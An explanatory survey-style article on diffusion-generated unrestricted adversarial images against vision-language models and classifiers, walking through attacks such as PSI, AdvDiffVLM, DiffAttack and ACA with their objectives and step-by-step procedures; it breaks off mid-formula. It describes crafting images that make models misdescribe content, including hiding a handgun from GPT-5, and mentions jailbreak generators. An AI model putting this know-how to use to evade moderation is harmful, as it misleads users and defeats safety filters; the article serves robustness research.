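# Diffusion-generated unrestricted adversarial images against vision-language models

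## What an unrestricted adversarial image is and how a diffusion model makes one

An adversarial image is an image designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Early work targeted classifiers, which assign an image one of a fixed set of labels. Much of the newer work targets vision-language models (VLMs), such as GPT-5 and the open model LLaVA, which take an image and text as input and answer in text.

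Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, altered a photograph of a piano in a way that, by their account, a person does not notice, and GPT-5 then described a horse and a carriage. Their method, Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), steers a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it little by little. Two older attacks on the same photograph were less successful. After one, GPT-5 still described a piano, and described it as perturbed. After the other, it reported a horse "overlaid" on the picture, which would make a reader suspicious.

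The attacker starts from a source image, here the photograph of the piano, and chooses a target image, here a picture with a horse in it. The goal is for the model to describe the altered source as it would describe the target. PSI is an unrestricted attack because it sets no fixed cap on how much each pixel may differ from its starting value; the result only has to look natural. Its predecessor AdvDiffVLM, introduced in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024), is also unrestricted. Both teams claim that their images fool unseen models more often than images built under a pixel cap, and that they look better.

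### What the attacker has to work with

The attacker cannot look inside the model he wants to fool, called the victim model. Yao and colleagues assume a strict version of this, in which he has no access to the victim's weights, gradients, architecture or training data and cannot send it trial queries. He can only make an image and leave it where the victim will later take it in. He cannot change the user's question or the system's instructions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) presented AttackVLM, an attack that became the starting point for much of this work. The paper also tested a looser setting in which the attacker sends the victim many slightly altered copies of an image and uses its text answers to estimate which changes help. AdvDiffVLM and PSI do not use such queries.

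The attack is also targeted, meaning that it aims for a particular wrong description. This is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong description.

The attacker does have a surrogate model, an open model whose weights he can download and whose gradients he can therefore compute. The gradient gives, for every value in the image, how much a small change in that value would raise or lower some score. The usual surrogate is CLIP. As *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes it, CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and training on a very large set of captioned images teaches them to match pictures with their texts. Each encoder turns its input into a feature vector, a long list of numbers. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of several text labels and choosing the nearest.

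"Nearest" means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Most attacks on VLMs use this quantity as their objective. If $F$ is the surrogate's image encoder, $x_{adv}$ the attack image and $x_{tar}$ the target image, the attacker tries to make

$$\cos\big(F(x_{adv}),F(x_{tar})\big)=\frac{F(x_{adv})\cdot F(x_{tar})}{\|F(x_{adv})\|\,\|F(x_{tar})\|}$$

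as large as possible, by following its gradient with respect to the image.

An attacker can instead match the image to a target sentence, since CLIP also handles text. Zhao and colleagues tried both methods. On one CLIP encoder, an unaltered photograph had a similarity of 0.142 to an unrelated target sentence, and a picture that a text-to-image model generated from that sentence had 0.313. Matching the attack image to the generated picture gave 0.302, while matching it directly to the sentence gave 0.570. That is nearly twice the generated picture's score, so the attack image probably exploits a quirk of the encoder. Zhao and colleagues distrusted direct matching for another reason, citing research suggesting that models like CLIP treat a sentence as a bag of words. Later attacks, including AdvDiffVLM and PSI, match image to image.

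The objective doesn't include the victim model. The attacker builds the image using the surrogate and hopes it also works on the victim, in which case the attack has transferred. Transfer is plausible because many VLMs, including LLaVA, use CLIP or a variant of it as their image encoder and leave its weights unchanged (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *Robust CLIP*, also reports that swapping in a hardened CLIP, without retraining the rest of the model, stopped attacks that use manipulated images, so at least some of the weakness is in the encoder.

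But fooling a surrogate model is easy, and nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the attack to transfer to other models. Guo and colleagues ran a standard attack, which limits how much each pixel can change, on four CLIP encoders at once. When they tested the images on UniDiffuser, a VLM that contains one of those encoders, its answers named the target's main object for 99.1% of the images. The rate was only 0.9% on BLIP-2, whose encoder was not among the four.

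### The pixel cap and what it is for

Left to itself, the objective has a silly solution. The attacker can hand in the target image, whose cosine similarity with itself is 1. Something has to tie the attack image to the source image, and for most attacks that something is a cap on pixel changes. A bounded attack solves

$$\max_{x_{adv}}\ \cos\big(F(x_{adv}),F(x_{tar})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

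where $x$ is the source image and the $\ell_\infty$ norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change made to any single value. A digital photograph usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and attack code rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The usual budget is $\epsilon=16/255$, about 6% of the full range. A red value of 120 may therefore end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Every value may move that far at once, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent: take a small step that raises the similarity, push any value that has left its permitted range back to the edge of it, and repeat. Guo and colleagues gave each of the bounded attacks in their comparison 300 rounds of this.

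Besides keeping the change hard to see, the cap lets an attack image keep its source image's label. Calling a model's answer wrong requires knowing the right one, and asking people to label every attack image is expensive. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that if somebody has already labelled the source image and the attack image is close enough to it under a norm, the label still holds. Goodfellow also shows that some norms do this badly. Under three common ones (the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes and the ordinary straight-line distance), two different handwritten digits can be closer to each other than a digit is to a noisy copy of itself.

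The $\ell_\infty$ norm avoids that problem, but no pixel norm matches human perception well. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of rotating a photograph by a degree or two, which a person hardly notices but which produces a large pixel-by-pixel difference. Conversely, a change that is small in the norm can remove an edge that matters to a viewer. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in such a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

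Two adversarial images can stay within the same limit on pixel changes, yet one can look far worse than the other. Yao and colleagues compared six attacks on VLMs, all limited to 16/255, using LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images in a neural network's features. Lower scores mean the images are more alike, and the attacks' scores ranged from 0.209 to 0.478.

### Giving up the cap

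The idea of dropping the norm altogether comes from two papers of 2018, both about classifiers. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put it as a definition. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that human judges would give to an image $x$, and $f(x)$ the label that the classifier gives. The unrestricted adversarial images are then

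$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{x\in\mathcal{O}\;:\;o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

that is, every realistic image on which people and the model disagree. The bounded kind is the part of this set that lies within $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified image from some collection. So "unrestricted" names the larger set, and a bounded adversarial image is a special case of it.

Song and colleagues' 2018 paper argues for dropping the pixel norm mainly on the basis of what an attacker might want to do. Someone trying to fool a self-driving car could put stickers on a stop sign, but could also make a new sign, smaller and in a different font, that every driver still reads as a stop sign. A pixel norm isn't useful for describing such a sign, because the sign is not a small change to any photograph. Later papers usually give a different reason for dropping the norm, which is that it doesn't match human perception. Guo and colleagues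 give this reason, and Yao and colleagues attribute it to Song and colleagues.

Without the norm, something else has to establish that an image is realistic and what it shows. To keep images plausible, Song and colleagues searched the outputs of a generative adversarial network (GAN), adjusting its input noise until the classifier gave a wrong label while a second classifier, trained along with the GAN, still gave the intended one. Five paid workers then looked at each result, and their majority vote fixed its true label. The approach got past defences built around a norm cap, including one with a proof that, for 94.2% of a set of test digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on the 0-to-1 scale) could alter the classifier's answer. Song and colleagues produced digits that this classifier misread every time, and the workers' majority vote still matched the intended digit for 88.8% of them.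 As the researchers note, this does not refute the proof, which concerns a different kind of attacker.

The same paper also reports two weaker results. People shown a generated digit next to a genuine one picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell. The generated digits were less noticeable than those from a capped attack pushed to a similar success rate, which people picked out 92.9% of the time, but they were far from unnoticeable. Dropping the cap also did not by itself make the attack transfer well to other classifiers. The most vulnerable of the other classifiers misclassified 22.9% of the digits built against the first. A second version of the attack also adds a capped layer of pixel noise to each digit and tunes that noise, together with the GAN's input, to fool the first classifier. With this version, the highest error rate among the others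 was 37.0%, on a different classifier than before.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) relied on human judgement alone to decide what an image shows. They proposed a contest in which defenders submit a model that tells birds from bicycles and attackers may submit any image. An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the image plainly shows one of the two, but the model confidently answers the other. The model may abstain on doubtful images, but on no more than a fifth of a set of clean ones. They dropped the norm limit because a defence against small changes to all pixels gives no protection against a small rotation.

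The attacks in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) are an intermediate case, because they keep a cap on the change but measure it in LPIPS. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attackers into five grades by how much they may change: a change that nobody can detect; any change that preserves the content; any input that arouses no suspicion; any input that carries some required content; and anything at all. The right grade depends on who will see the result. People watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate heavy cropping if it gets the stream past a copyright filter, so it would make no sense to require invisible changes there.

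The attack on the piano is a content-preserving change, since the attacker starts from a given photograph and the piano has to stay a piano. Nothing about the picture should look odd, either. One realistic setting for such an attack is content moderation. Yao and colleagues show an altered image of a handgun in which GPT-5 failed to recognise the gun.

The 2018 definition needs some adapting for a model that answers in sentences, because there is no longer one correct label, only descriptions that fit the picture more or less well. This lets an unrestricted attack appear to succeed without causing a mistake. Suppose the attacker paints a small, natural-looking horse beside the piano, and the VLM mentions a horse. A person would mention it too, so by Song and colleagues' standard the model has made no mistake. A pixel cap makes such an addition hard. Without the cap, only a comparison with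 what people see can rule this out. A score for natural appearance cannot, because the painted horse looks natural.

### Noise, denoising and the score

AdvDiffVLM and PSI use a diffusion model where Song and colleagues used a GAN. Guo and colleagues say that GAN-based attacks produced poor images. A diffusion model learns from a process that destroys pictures. Take a clean image $x_0$ and mix in random noise over many small steps, numbered from 1 to $T$. The result after $t$ steps can be written down in one go:

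$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an image of pure random noise (the bounded attack uses the same letter for its cap). The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_t$, each slightly below 1, so it falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. When $\bar\alpha_t=0.81$, the noisy image is 0.9 times the photograph plus about 0.44 times the noise, and the subject is still recognizable. When $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, hardly any of the photograph is left.

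The model is a neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ whose training consists of guessing, from the noisy picture and the step number, which noise went in. The penalty for a bad guess is the squared difference $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network predicts:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

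where $z$ is a bit of fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. Each such update is a denoising step.

All the attacks that steer a diffusion model rely on a second interpretation of the predicted noise. Suppose every possible picture has a probability density $p$, high for pictures that resemble the training photographs and low for static. The gradient $\nabla\log p(x)$, called the score, is the direction in which changing the picture $x$ raises its probability density fastest. Nobody can compute $p$ itself for photographs, but the network's noise prediction gives the score with almost no extra computation.

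To see why, fix a clean image $x_0$. By the mixing formula, the noisy picture $x_t$ follows a bell curve centred on $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$ with variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$. The gradient of the logarithm of a bell curve points back to its centre:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\mid x_0)=-\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{1-\bar\alpha_t}=-\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

In practice one has only $x_t$, and many clean images could have led to it. The score of $x_t$ is the average of the expression above over all of them, weighted by how probable each is given $x_t$. A network trained on squared error learns exactly that kind of average, since the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean. Hence

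$$\nabla\log p(x_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The minus sign makes sense because noise makes a picture less probable, so moving against the noise makes it more probable. Substituting this relation into the denoising step turns the step into a small move along the score, plus the random term. Yao and colleagues therefore treat every denoising step as a push towards naturalness. That is fair if "natural" means probable according to a network trained on a particular collection of images, at a particular noise level, but a person may still find the picture strange.

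In many current models, the $x$ in these formulas is a compressed code rather than pixels. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines latent diffusion as diffusion that works inside the compressed code of an autoencoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a smaller array of numbers and back again. Writers on these attacks also use "latent" for the noisy array $x_t$ at any stage, compressed or not.

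### Starting from a given photograph

To alter a photograph of a piano, an attacker first finds a latent from which the diffusion model can reproduce that photograph, a step called inversion. If the attacker started from pure noise, the model would generate a different picture.

The crude way is to apply the mixing formula up to some intermediate step $t^*$ and denoise from there. If $t^*$ is small, the outcome resembles the source, but the details that the noise drowned come back as the model's own inventions. A more careful way uses a sampler called DDIM, which leaves out the random term $\sigma_t z$. Every denoising step is then a fixed function of the current latent, and one can run the steps backwards. From $x_t$ the network's noise prediction gives an estimate of the clean image,

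$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and mixing $\hat x_0$ with the same predicted noise at the next noise level up gives $x_{t+1}$. Running this from the photograph to step $t^*$ yields a latent from which the ordinary DDIM steps rebuild roughly the same photograph. The match is only rough because each backward step uses the prediction made at $x_t$ where the one at $x_{t+1}$ belongs.

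One can also keep the randomness and record it. Noise the photograph separately to each level, which gives $\hat x_{t^*},\dots,\hat x_1$, and then work out which random term would have carried the denoising step from one of these to the next:

$$\hat\epsilon_t=\frac{\hat x_{t-1}-\mu(\hat x_t,t)}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu$ is the denoising step without its random part. Replaying the steps with these stored terms in place of fresh noise returns the source exactly, by construction. If somebody disturbs the latent on the way, the stored terms go on adding information about the source at every step. Yao and colleagues use this version, known as DDPM inversion.

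### Guidance

Inversion followed by plain denoising only gives the photograph back. To turn it into an attack, something has to pull the latent towards the target while the denoising goes on, and that is guidance. It began as a way to make a diffusion model draw a chosen kind of thing with the help of a classifier, and it follows from Bayes' rule. If $c$ is the condition that the picture should meet, then

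$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{p(x)\,p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}$$

Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$. The term $p(c)$ does not depend on the picture, so it drops out:

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid c)=\nabla\log p(x)+\nabla\log p(c\mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the score, which the diffusion model provides. The second is the gradient of a classifier's log probability that the picture meets the condition. Both carry a plus sign, and with a minus sign in front of the classifier term the picture would move away from the condition. Because the predicted noise is the score with its sign flipped and its size rescaled, adding a gradient to the score amounts to subtracting it from the noise:

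$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The number $s$, the guidance scale, sets how hard the classifier pulls.

An attacker replaces the classifier with the surrogate and $\log p(c\mid x_t)$ with the cosine similarity $\cos(F(x_t),F(x_{tar}))$, so the condition becomes "the surrogate's features match those of the target image". Because a cosine is not a log probability, Bayes' rule no longer guarantees that the result is a sample from any particular distribution, and the attacker has to find a good value of $s$ by trial. The diffusion model needs no retraining.

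At every step, the score pulls the latent towards images that are probable under the diffusion model, while the surrogate's gradient pulls it towards the features of a horse. With a small $s$ the result is still the original piano, but the horse becomes visible if $s$ is too large. A greater depth $t^*$ means starting from a noisier latent, which gives the diffusion model more influence over the result. However, Yao and colleagues note that a long run of denoising can also remove the details that fool the surrogate, because the diffusion model treats them as noise.

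## Changing the latent of a photograph: the attacks that came first

Guidance is only one way to use a diffusion model in an attack, and several of the early attacks on classifiers did something else. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose survey catalogues fifty papers, sort the attacks by the job that the diffusion model does in them. They have six classes:

- A trained generator. The attacker trains a diffusion model to produce attacks. DiffusionAttacker, for instance, is a text model that rewrites harmful requests into forms that a chatbot will answer, and its training uses the chatbot's gradients.
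- A frozen model with a changed latent. The attacker downloads a finished diffusion model, leaves its weights alone and searches for a latent that denoises into an image that fools the victim.
- A frozen model with guidance. The weights stay as they are, and the attacker adds a gradient to the denoising steps.
- Off-the-shelf inference. The attacker runs the model unchanged and takes what comes out. One such attack gives a diffusion language model a harmful answer and has it fill in the question that would come before.
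- A renderer. A text-to-image model draws a picture that the attacker uses as an ingredient, and no gradient passes through the diffusion model.
- A victim. The diffusion model itself is what the attacker wants to fool.

The survey has ten entries on vision-language models, and only two of them, AdvDiffVLM and a 2024 attack by Xu and colleagues, steer the sampling. It leaves out PSI, which also does so. Six entries use diffusion only to render images. In AttackVLM, for example, the diffusion model only generates the target picture. In HADES, Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model that denoises compressed codes, generates a scene to go with a harmful request, and the attacker optimises only a layer of pixel noise on top. Of the remaining two entries, one trains a generator of additive noise that Alotaibi and Ahmed do not count as a true diffusion sampler, and the other attacks image-to-image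 diffusion models.

### Searching for one better latent

In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues presented DiffAttack, an untargeted attack on image classifiers. They believe it is the first attack built on a diffusion model.

The attacker begins with DDIM inversion. Out of a schedule of 20 steps he inverts only 5, which gives a lightly noised latent $x_{t^*}$ that still determines most of the picture. He then optimises the numbers in that latent. Let $f$ be the surrogate classifier, $y$ the photograph's correct label, and $J$ the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that $f$ assigns to $y$. The first part of the objective is

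$$\min_{x_{t^*}}\ L_{attack}=-J\big(f(x_0'),y\big),\qquad x_0'=\text{Denoise}\circ\cdots\circ\text{Denoise}\,(x_{t^*})$$

The attack runs each candidate latent through all five denoising steps, passes the result to the classifier, and backpropagates the gradient through the same five steps. The search takes 30 rounds, so one photograph requires 150 denoising steps forward and 150 backward.

Chen and colleagues think that sending the change through the denoiser helps the attack survive purification, a defence that removes many attacks by adding noise to an input image and denoising it again. A change to the latent goes through five denoising steps before it becomes an image, and these steps mostly remove fine noise of the kind a bounded attack leaves on the pixels. They report that larger patterns that follow the content of the picture remain. They also tried the usual way of editing a picture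 with a text-to-image model, which is to change the embedding of the prompt (the numbers that represent its words) and leave the latent alone, but the resulting images transferred poorly to other classifiers.

Two further terms in the objective use attention maps inside Stable Diffusion. The network takes in the prompt through cross-attention, which computes a weight for each word at each location in the latent:

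$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $Q$ comes from the features of the latent, $K$ from the word embeddings, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. In a picture of bananas and a pineapple, the map for "pineapple" is highest where the pineapple is. DiffAttack uses the correct label as the prompt, averages the maps over the denoising steps to get $\bar A$, and minimises the variance, $L_{transfer}=\mathrm{Var}(\bar A)$. The variance is lowest when every location has the same weight, which means the diffusion model no longer connects the label with any part of the picture. Chen and colleagues argue that Stable Diffusion can recognise objects because it learned from many captioned images. If so, an image that defeats this recognition has a better chance of defeating classifiers that the attacker has never seen.

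Self-attention compares the locations of the latent with one another, and its maps record the layout of the scene. The attacker denoises an untouched copy of the latent alongside the altered one and penalises the squared difference between their maps, $L_{structure}=\|S-S_{fix}\|_2^2$. The whole objective is

$$L=10\,L_{attack}+10000\,L_{transfer}+100\,L_{structure}$$

The large weight on the middle term probably just makes up for the small size of the variance.

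The shallow inversion also keeps the picture recognisable. A diffusion model settles the layout in its early denoising steps and adds fine detail in the late ones, so an attack confined to the last quarter of the schedule starts after the layout is set. Chen and colleagues found that a deeper inversion distorts the image, while one that is too shallow does not let the attacker change it enough.

Holding the structure costs a good deal of success. With the classifier VGG-19 as surrogate, ten other classifiers still labelled 38.2% of DiffAttack's images correctly on average, against 89.4% of the clean photographs. Without the structure controls the figure fell to 25.5%, but the LPIPS distance from the source rose from 0.150 to 0.279. Bounded attacks make much the same trade. The best single one left accuracy at 49.0% with an LPIPS of 0.155, and a stack of several bounded techniques brought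 it down to 26.2% with an LPIPS of 0.295. So DiffAttack led by about 11 points among images that stay close to the source, and by less than a point once both sides accept more visible change. (In pixels the comparison looks quite different, since one DiffAttack image moves a single value by 0.84 of the full range, where the bounded attacks stop at 0.063.)

The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which appeared in 2023, also optimises a single latent but starts from far more noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, describe it as a search over $z_T$, the latent at the far end of the inversion. Inverting that far makes it harder to get the photograph back, partly because of how Stable Diffusion follows a prompt. At each denoising step the network predicts the noise once with the prompt $C$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates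 the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

This is classifier-free guidance. A $w$ above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but it also magnifies the small errors of DDIM inversion, and over many steps the result can drift far from the photograph. Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting the empty prompt's embedding separately at each step so that the denoising path retraces the inversion path.

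ACA then keeps the adjusted embeddings $\{\varnothing_t\}$ fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to the latent:

$$\max_{\delta}\ J\Big(f\big(D(R(z_T+\delta,\,C,\{\varnothing_t\}))\big),\,y\Big)$$

where $R$ is the whole denoising run and $D$ is the decoder that turns the compressed code into pixels. The loss is again the classifier's cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues' account has nothing in it like DiffAttack's attention terms, so what holds the picture together is the inversion, the prompt and the size of $\delta$. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the search projected gradient descent on the latent, which implies a cap on $\delta$. That cap does not limit the pixels, because a small change to the initial noise can end up as a different object or background.

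According to Alotaibi and Ahmed's summary, ACA's success rates were 13 to 50% higher than those of earlier unrestricted attacks on ordinary classifiers, and 17 to 48% higher on defended ones. But ACA is slow: Wang and colleagues measured more than 200 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with about 30 for DiffAttack.

### A change at every denoising step

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, a different team from the one behind DiffAttack, did not put the whole attack into one latent. As Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it, AdvDiffuser makes a change at each denoising step, to the network's current estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$. That amounts to moving the next latent. Under the DDIM rule, a change $\delta_t$ to the estimate gives

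$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(\hat x_0+\delta_t)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

so the latent shifts by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\delta_t$. Early on, when the latent is mostly noise, the shift is small. Near the end almost all of $\delta_t$ reaches the picture, with few denoising steps left to smooth it.

AdvDiffuser finds the change to the latent by projected gradient descent on the loss of the classifier under attack. To keep the subject recognisable, it uses a class activation map, a heat map computed from the classifier that marks the regions that contributed most to its label. The attack leaves those regions mostly alone and changes the less important ones. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the grass would change more than the dog.

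Alotaibi and Ahmed list success rates near 100% against the top defended classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by how well they withstand attacks. The attacker had full access to the classifier in those tests, so the results don't measure transfer. The attack's mechanism is closer to guidance than those of DiffAttack and ACA. Guo and colleagues used the attack as the point of comparison for their own method, AdvDiffVLM, which they say embeds more of the target's meaning in the image.

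Other classifier attacks added a gradient to the sampling process. AdvDiff (2024) uses one kind of guidance during the denoising steps and another to choose the initial noise. SCA, also from 2024, used DDPM inversion, as PSI later did.

### Models trained on captioned images

In 2024, the same year as AdvDiffVLM, Xu and colleagues took an early step beyond attacking classifiers with *Highly Transferable Diffusion-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack on Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, published at ACM Multimedia. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the attack changes the cross-attention activations of Stable Diffusion during sampling, whereas DiffAttack changes the latent and uses cross-attention only as a term in the loss.

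Their targets were CLIP and three other models that learned from captioned images, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. The tasks were retrieval, in which a model ranks captions for a picture or pictures for a caption, and answering questions about a picture. The photographs came from MSCOCO and Flickr30K, two standard captioned collections. Alotaibi and Ahmed report strong transfer among the four models but give no success rates, so their summary can't be used to compare the work with a bounded attack or with AdvDiffVLM. They also treat the work separately from attacks on chat models. A model that ranks captions doesn't have to write one, so even a high success rate in retrieval would not show that LLaVA would describe the wrong object when given the same image.

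### Drift, warped backgrounds and a quality filter

Two AAAI 2026 papers describe what went wrong in the classifier attacks. Both tested their criticisms only with untargeted attacks on image classifiers, so the lessons apply to VLMs at most by analogy.

Wang and colleagues object to optimising a single latent because the attacker changes it only once, at the start, and the remaining denoising steps run without correction. They denoised the clean and altered latents and compared the two noise predictions at each step by their inner product. The gap between the predictions grew as denoising went on and was widest at the last step. They suspect two causes. The first is that the text prompt may be ambiguous or conflict with the photograph, and classifier-free guidance amplifies its influence. The second is that the network was trained on latents with a typical mean and variance for each noise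 level. An attacked latent no longer has these statistics, so the predictions get worse and move the next latent even further from them.

In their side-by-side pictures, DiffAttack distorted the content and ACA altered the image fundamentally. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, ACA fooled the other classifiers 63.9% of the time and DiffAttack 60.4%, but ACA also changed the images more, with an LPIPS of 0.725 against DiffAttack's 0.237. Much of this difference is probably because ACA starts at $z_T$, so the diffusion model has to regenerate the entire picture, while DiffAttack uses only the last few steps.

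Their own attack, HAM, spreads the change over 12 denoising steps and does without a prompt. After each push it resets the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the altered latent $\hat z_t$ to those of the clean latent $z_t^*$ at the same step:

$$\hat z_t\leftarrow\mu(z_t^*)+\sigma(z_t^*)\,\frac{\hat z_t-\mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}$$

This keeps the pattern of the attack and removes the overall shift. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, HAM reached 66.6% with an LPIPS of 0.197, better than DiffAttack on both measures. With the classifier Inception-v3 as surrogate, however, ACA transferred better, 62.3% to 56.1%. The LPIPS figures are comparable only within this paper. Chen and colleagues report 0.137 for DiffAttack with the same surrogate, which would be better than HAM's score, but they presumably computed LPIPS differently.

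Zhao, Liang and colleagues, in *ObjectAdv*, complain about where the changes land. An attack on the whole latent also bends shapes in the background, where a viewer notices them and where they do little to change the label. ObjectAdv therefore uses the cross-attention map for the label to find the object, turns it into a mask $M$ (1 on the object, 0 elsewhere), and restores the clean latent everywhere else:

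$$z\leftarrow M\cdot z_{adv}+(1-M)\cdot z_{clean}$$

AdvDiffuser instead preserves the object and changes its surroundings. Attacking only the object creates a mismatch along the border between the altered object and the untouched background, so ObjectAdv needs an extra loss term to smooth it.

The attack fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate 99.5% of the time without the mask and 99.2% with it, so changing the background added almost nothing to the attack on the surrogate. The mask also lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 39.56 to 26.79. FID measures how far the feature statistics of a set of images are from those of a reference set of photographs, so lower is better.

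Zhao, Liang and colleagues also make the more serious claim that the high transfer of earlier attacks comes mainly from distortion. To test this, they rescored the attacks after a quality filter that passed only images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 22 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the average squared pixel difference from the source, and a higher value means the image is closer to it. Averaged over six classifiers, including the surrogate, DiffAttack's success rate fell from 67.8% to 36.7% and ACA's from 63.9% to 7.7%. ObjectAdv's fell only from 54.3% to 50.4%, which moved it from the weakest of the three attacks to the strongest.

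The results depend strongly on the choice of filter. A PSNR of 22 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 8% of the full range per value, so filtering by PSNR amounts to limiting a pixel norm. A bounded attack at 16/255 always passes because it can't score below 24 decibels, while an unrestricted attack that recolours a wall convincingly would fail. When Zhao, Liang and colleagues filtered by FID instead, ACA kept a success rate of 49.9%, though DiffAttack did even worse than under the PSNR filter, at 28.2%.

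Their own figures for DiffAttack also count against the charge that distortion causes the transfer. The PSNR filter cut DiffAttack's success on the surrogate from 96.3% to 54.2%, evidently because images that fail the filter count as failed attacks. Transfer is therefore easier to judge as a share of success on the surrogate. That share fell only from 79% to 74% on VGG-19 and from 53% to 51% on a vision transformer (ViT-B), so the DiffAttack images that stay close to the photograph transferred almost as well as the full set. ACA's share on the transformer dropped from 58% to 42%. Distortion may have helped there, although the 42% is based on only the 12.5% of ACA's images that both passed the filter and fooled the surrogate.

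## Steering the predicted noise towards a target: AdvDiffVLM

Like AdvDiffuser, AdvDiffVLM keeps the diffusion model's weights fixed and intervenes at every denoising step. AdvDiffuser changes the image directly, running an inner loop of projected gradient descent at each step, while AdvDiffVLM computes one gradient per step and adds it to the predicted noise. This is classifier guidance with a target image in place of a class label.

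In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the source image shows a seagull walking on a beach and the target caption is "A cake that has various gelatins in it." Given the attack image, LLaVA described a partly eaten cake with chocolate and white frosting. The description omits the gelatins but still counts as a success, because their rule requires only the target's main object.

Guo and colleagues used a diffusion model partly for speed. Bounded attacks approach the target in many small steps, and when they tried larger steps, the similarity to the target image swung up and down. They expected the diffusion model's score to help because it carries information about what natural images look like, which bounded attacks lack.

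### One pass, step by step

The attacker starts from a caption and needs a matching image, so Guo and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate a target image for each of 1,000 MSCOCO captions. Their source images came from a dataset made for an adversarial-attack competition at NeurIPS 2017.

Next, AdvDiffVLM adds noise to the source image, going only a fifth of the way through the schedule ($t^*=0.2$). It uses the mixing formula with random noise, which is cruder than inversion. Because the noise is random, the photograph loses some fine detail even without any push towards the target.

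Denoising then runs back from there with the DDIM sampler. At each step, the attack does the following:

1. It adds fresh noise to the source image, up to the current noise level, and copies a small square of the result into the attack latent. A mask determines which square.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between the latent and the target image on four CLIP encoders (the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32). It adds these up with a weight for each encoder and takes the gradient with respect to the latent.
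3. It clips every value of the gradient to between −0.0025 and 0.0025.
4. It multiplies the clipped gradient by the guidance scale, 35, and combines it with the predicted noise.
5. It takes an ordinary DDIM step with the altered noise.

In symbols, with $F_i$ for the $i$-th encoder, $w_i$ for its weight and $\delta$ for the clipping threshold, the guided noise should be

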